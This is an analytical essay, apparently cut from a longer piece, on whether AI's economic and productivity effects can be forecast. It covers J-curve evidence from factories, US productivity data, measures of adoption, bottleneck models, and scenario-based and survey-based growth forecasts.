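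Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. TFP was 1.33 percent lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in the study's index of AI use. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. This is evidence against the explanation that struggling factories were more likely to try AI.

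A second method, meant to isolate AI's causal effect, produced a loss of about 44 percent. This estimate applies to businesses that adopted AI but would not have done so if they had lacked the skills, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical. The smaller estimate is a better guide to the average factory, although it is weaker evidence that AI caused the loss.

Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use went with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater use went with 0.8 percent growth in employment, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5 percent. These comparisons cover only businesses that survived, so they overstate the later gains the average adopter could expect. The researchers also did not know the exact year each business adopted AI, and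 their performance data end in 2022, so they could not tell when gains began to outweigh losses.

The study shows that during the dip, factories using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older factories lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. These losses were real, whereas the dip in the 2021 model comes from output that statisticians fail to count. The factory study therefore supports Brynjolfsson's claim that gains arrive late, but gives little support to his claim that statistics miss part of them.

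### Whether a delay can excuse any result

A theory that predicts poor results now and good results later is hard to disprove. Syverson (2026) writes that even if measured productivity kept growing slowly while AI was in wide use, this would not show that AI was having no effect. He adds that with earlier technologies, the figures could understate productivity for well over a decade. A critic can reasonably object that no productivity figure published in the next ten years could then count against the theory.

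The reply is that the model also makes two predictions economists can check: firms are making large intangible investments, and measured productivity will eventually rise. The first limits how much growth the statistics could be missing. For them to miss 1.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year, the size of Goldman's forecast for labor productivity, uncounted investment would have to rise by roughly 1.5 percent of output every year, reaching about 15 percent of output after ten years. Spending on that scale would be visible in company budgets, surveys of how employees spend their time, and the market value of firms that use AI.

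The second condition is weaker because the model does not set a date for the upturn. The wait depends on how long firms keep increasing their intangible investment, which economists have to estimate separately for each technology. A J-curve forecast of AI's effects can therefore be proved wrong only if the forecaster adds a deadline.

Economists can also look for effects of AI outside the productivity statistics. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish administrative registers to check whether workers' earnings and hours changed after they adopted AI. Syverson cites their 2026 paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, among several studies that suggest AI had "remarkably little employment effect, positive or negative" in its first couple of years. These findings are a reason to doubt that AI has already transformed the labor market, but they are a weak test of productivity, because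 a salaried employee who finishes a report in half the time may write a second one without any change in pay or recorded hours. The registers also do not show whether an employer is building intangible capital.

### Whether the gains are visible in US data

According to Syverson, US labor productivity growth has risen from about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate continued for a decade, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than at the old rate. Growth was faster still in the boom of 1995 to 2004, at nearly 3 percent a year.

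For Brynjolfsson, faster growth would be the upturn that the J-curve predicts. But it is hard to credit AI with starting the pickup, which began in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. Syverson points to one such cause, the increase in job changes and new businesses as the economy emerged from the pandemic. He thinks AI could be contributing now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

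Whether AI contributed to the pickup in measured productivity depends partly on where the economy is on the J-curve. If firms are still increasing their investment in reorganization, measured productivity should understate actual productivity, and the pickup has happened in spite of AI or for other reasons. If firms have begun to benefit from earlier investment, AI could explain part of the pickup. Syverson says it is too early to know with much precision where on the curve the economy is.

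He also compared sectors. If AI were behind the pickup, productivity growth should have risen most where firms use AI most. It did tend to rise more in those sectors, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Productivity accelerated sharply in retail, which uses little AI, and leaving retail out makes the correlation more than twice as strong. Syverson warns against relying on that result, since dropping an inconvenient sector can make almost any pattern look stronger.

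The official accounts have no separate entry for AI, so they do not directly measure its effect on productivity. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimates that effect indirectly from industry data. Its main model indicates that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust when the researchers change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

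Evidence from companies is more favorable, though less representative. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker found a median productivity gain of around 30 percent among companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks, mainly in customer support and software development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level'*). Only 10 percent of management teams in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had given such figures, and 1 percent had quantified AI's effect on earnings. Companies with good results have more reason to publish them, so the 30 percent probably overstates the usual gain. Across the economy, Walker found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity.

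*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of US executives. The productivity gains the executives perceived from AI were larger than the measured gains. This could be the J-curve effect, with firms building capital that their accounts omit, but the executives could also be overestimating the benefits of a technology they had chosen to buy.

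A few years before 2025, Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, bet $400 on how fast US productivity would grow this decade, as Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* reported. The wager, registered on the website Long Bets, tests one version of Brynjolfsson's forecast and runs until 2029. Gordon expects AI to raise productivity, but by much less than electricity did, and doubts that AI can automate enough work to change the national figures much. Brynjolfsson expects AI to pay off much faster than electricity, which took about 30 years, because people can use AI without special equipment or skills.

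Brynjolfsson was ahead in the bet in March 2025, after productivity had grown by 2.7 percent in 2024. The bet is on measured growth, so any gains that the statistics miss do not count. Growth has to be measured but does not have to come from AI, so he could win even if AI did not cause it.

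## Whether adoption and economy-wide effects can be forecast before AI has spread

Goldman Sachs, Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson all had to make assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI and how the rest of the economy would respond. Economists can check the first assumption against new surveys every few months. They have less evidence to check the second against, because most of the response comes after many firms have adopted AI.

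### Two ways to forecast adoption

One method is historical analogy, in which forecasters measure how long an earlier technology took to spread and assume AI will take about as long. Goldman arrived at its 20-year lag this way. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users join. Early data show where the curve starts but are little help in predicting how steep it will become.

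Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that in mid-2026 Americans used AI for 10 percent of the work it could affect. They draw three curves from that point, reaching 20, 40 and 60 percent by the start of 2030. Under their formula, the slowest curve is at about 12 percent after one year and the fastest at about 19 percent. Results from surveys that define AI use differently can vary by more than the gap between those two figures.

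The choice of analogy also affects how long forecasters expect the gains to last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. The dynamo led to further inventions in many industries, and the microscope improved research, so their effects on growth lasted longer. Forecasters cannot tell from adoption figures which kind of technology AI is, because all three kinds can spread quickly.

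The other method estimates where AI is worth its cost, as in the study behind Acemoglu's 23 percent. Suppose a task costs a firm $30,000 a year in wages, and an AI system costs $60,000 to install and $20,000 a year to run. Over three years the system costs $120,000 and saves $90,000, so the firm does not buy it. If the running cost falls by two-thirds, the total drops to $80,000 and the firm buys it. But if installation costs $80,000, the total is $100,000 even at the lower running cost, and the firm still does not buy it.

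This method requires a forecast of AI's future price and abilities, and both are changing fast. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. The cost of installing a system and reorganizing work around it may fall much more slowly. The method also assumes that firms notice profitable uses and act on them. Forecasts based on historical analogy allow for delays in doing so, but assume the delays will be as long as they were for earlier technologies.

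### How much Americans use AI now

The measured rate of AI adoption depends on whether a survey counts firms, workers or tasks. Korinek and colleagues report three US Census Bureau figures for late 2025, ranging from 18 to 32 percent. The highest weights firms by number of employees, so it mainly shows that larger firms are more likely to use AI, not that 32 percent of workers use it. The latest Census figure, 25.0 percent of establishments, is not directly comparable with the 18 percent of firms, because an establishment is a single place of business and a large firm may have hundreds.

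AI use is much lower when measured as a share of work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI helped workers with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. Korinek and colleagues start from 1.4 percent, because they estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of work and that people used it for a tenth of that. They call the 14 percent conservative, partly because it gives half weight to tasks where AI assists a worker.

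| Measure | Share | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% | Late 2025 | Korinek and colleagues |
| Firms whose workers use generative AI in their own tasks | 23% | Late 2025 | Korinek and colleagues |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | 32% | Late 2025 | Korinek and colleagues |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | 5.7% | End of 2025 | Todd |
| Work done with AI, as assumed in the scenarios | 1.4% | Mid-2026 | Korinek and colleagues |

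Carollo and colleagues conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. For a productivity forecast, the share of work done with AI matters more than the share of firms using it. A company where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot may count as an adopter even though its output will hardly change.

### Why use lags behind capability

Neil Thompson's two conditions, access to the right information and a cost low enough to be worthwhile, help explain the gap. A firm also has to fit the system into the rest of its work. Better models can lower the cost, but a hospital still needs permission to share patient records and has to decide who checks the results.

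Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people and organizations will set the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how trials could be made faster. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

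The argument explains why adoption can be slow, but it does not give an estimate of how long it will take. To forecast from it, an economist would have to estimate how long each obstacle will last, and firms and governments can shorten or lengthen that time.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

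Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, close to the actual score of 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, by 20 percentage points.

Most of Todd's measures concern what AI can do, and only two concern the economy. Forecasters expected workers to get help from AI on 4 percent of tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

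Revenue shows what customers pay for AI, which may be more or less than what they gain. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. People who underestimated the technology were therefore roughly right about the economy, at least over this short period. Their record gives little reason to raise a GDP forecast in proportion to the latest test scores.

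### From one firm to the whole economy

Even if economists knew how fast AI would spread, they would still need to forecast its general-equilibrium effects. A study inside one firm cannot measure these effects because it compares workers who have AI with colleagues who do not, and both groups face the same prices, customers and labor market. If AI changes any of these conditions, it changes them for both groups, so the change does not show up in the comparison.

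In the customer-support study, agents with AI resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, but the national gain could be larger or smaller than this suggests. If the number of problems stayed the same, the company would need about 13 percent fewer hours of work. It could cut its prices and win business from rivals, but some of its added output would then replace theirs. Once the rivals had AI too, prices would fall across the industry, and customers might ask for more support or spend the savings elsewhere. Agents' wages would depend on how much demand grew. Those who left could be more or less productive in their new jobs, and some might do work that did not exist before.

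Bottlenecks could limit how much AI raises output. Suppose people work 100 hours to make 100 units, and every unit requires all tasks in fixed proportions. AI then takes over tasks that took 10 of those hours, so they no longer take any human time. The remaining tasks take 0.9 hours per unit, so if people move the 10 saved hours to those tasks, they can make 100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111 units. Output rises by about 11 percent at most, however good AI becomes at the tasks it has taken over. If the people whose time was saved cannot do the remaining tasks, because they lack a license or the skill, output does not rise at all.

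Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which lets the economy shift somewhat toward tasks that have become cheap. With that elasticity, the limit in the example is about 23 percent. With an elasticity of 1 or more there is no limit, because cheap tasks can make up for scarce ones.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth near that rate is compatible with the bottleneck example, in which making 30 percent of labor free would raise the level of output by only 43 percent. If all of that gain came within two years, growth would average about 20 percent a year. It could stay that high only if AI kept automating more tasks or something else, such as investment, kept adding to output.

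### Three scenarios in place of one forecast

Because of this uncertainty, Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In their model, AI affects only cognitive jobs, such as management, professional, sales and office work. AI raises productivity and displaces some workers, who then look for jobs, mostly in other occupations.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
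|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces labor | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for workers per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
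| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows account for most of the difference in TFP between the scenarios, and a short calculation approximates the full model. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work (50 percent × 60 percent). Multiplying this by the log productivity gain (0.80) and labor's share of income (0.60) gives 14.4 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in the full model. The same calculation gives 3.2 percent for the substantial scenario and 0.7 percent for the modest one. The method is close to Acemoglu's, so the scenarios differ from his estimate mainly because of their inputs.

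The effects on workers depend heavily on assumptions unrelated to AI's abilities. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.2 percent lower than without AI if the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, and 30.1 percent higher if investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return. If wages in cognitive jobs adjust at once, they fall by 42 percent and unemployment among cognitive workers stays at 2.6 percent. If those wages adjust very slowly, they end up 2.8 percent higher, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

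The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic may benefit if customers and investors expect AI to have large effects. Korinek and colleagues state that the views are their own, and they list their inputs and provide an online tool for changing them. But even their lowest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain by the start of 2030, about four years before his decade ends, so a reader who finds Acemoglu persuasive would want a fourth, lower scenario.

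The model could also understate AI's effects. It leaves out advances in robotics and some ways faster research could speed up automation. It also leaves out recessions, including one in which displaced workers spend less and other people lose their jobs as a result.

### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are growing explosively but consider annual economic growth of 10 percent or more extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. They are responding partly to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year.

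Moll and Imas ask readers to think about how rich a country will be before thinking about its growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Describing growth this way makes double-digit rates sound implausible but doesn't provide evidence against them. They acknowledge that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labor.

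Their main argument is that explosive growth requires five conditions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents driven by AI do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

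The second condition is another form of the bottleneck problem. If AI makes legal documents almost free, people may spend the savings on childcare, housing or restaurant meals, which AI cannot produce as easily. The OECD economists allow for the same shift toward slow-growing sectors. The five conditions are a stronger argument against 15 percent growth than for 4 to 5 percent, because they do not show how much growth remains if one partly fails.

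Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12 percent, so the bet tests the most extreme predictions rather than their own baseline.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or the economy

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement. The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The economists included people who study AI, speakers at major conferences on AI and the economy, and faculty from the top 100 economics departments.

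Respondents first gave forecasts based on everything they expected to happen. They then gave new ones for each of three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
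- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can cut years of research to months or days.

The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5 percent, while typical forecasts are 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Economists forecast ordinary growth even though they gave a 61.4 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for growth by 2050 rose only to 3.5 percent. In that scenario they also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent, with AI causing about half of the decline.

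Economists' forecasts varied more when they all assumed the same rapid AI progress than in their overall forecasts. Karger and colleagues attribute most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes to differing views on the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less of it to differing views on how soon such AI will arrive. They contrast this with Cunningham's view that the pace of AI progress is the main source of disagreement.

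The scenarios also narrow down the sources of disagreement. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, which removes running costs as a reason for slow adoption. Economists who accept the same scenario may still disagree about how quickly firms will reorganize, what governments will permit, and how prices, investment and demand will respond. They may also disagree about how much AI will improve after 2030, because the scenarios describe AI in that year and many of the forecasts are for 2050.

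### Whether early forecasts are worth making

A forecast can be useful even when its result is unreliable, because it makes the forecaster state assumptions that others can check. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Aghion and Bunel for this purpose. The comparison narrows a vague disagreement about whether AI is overrated to questions researchers can study, such as what share of tasks is worth automating.

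Governments also have to make some decisions before the evidence is complete. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. In the extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI would require transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. A government that waited for clear evidence would have perhaps two years to set up such a program.

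The case against early forecasts is that the most important inputs cannot be measured yet. Firms learn what it costs to reorganize around AI by doing it, and people create new tasks only after the technology is in use. Historical averages are a poor substitute because they vary with the period chosen. Korinek and colleagues cite research showing that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. They also acknowledge that nobody can precisely estimate how quickly workers displaced by AI will find new jobs, because AI has not yet displaced many.

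This objection applies more strongly to a single figure for GDP in ten years than to forecasts of adoption over the next year or two, which forecasters can soon correct using surveys. It is also a reason to prefer policies that do not depend on choosing the right scenario. For example, a government could pass a law now that automatically extends unemployment benefits if unemployment among office workers rises above a set level.
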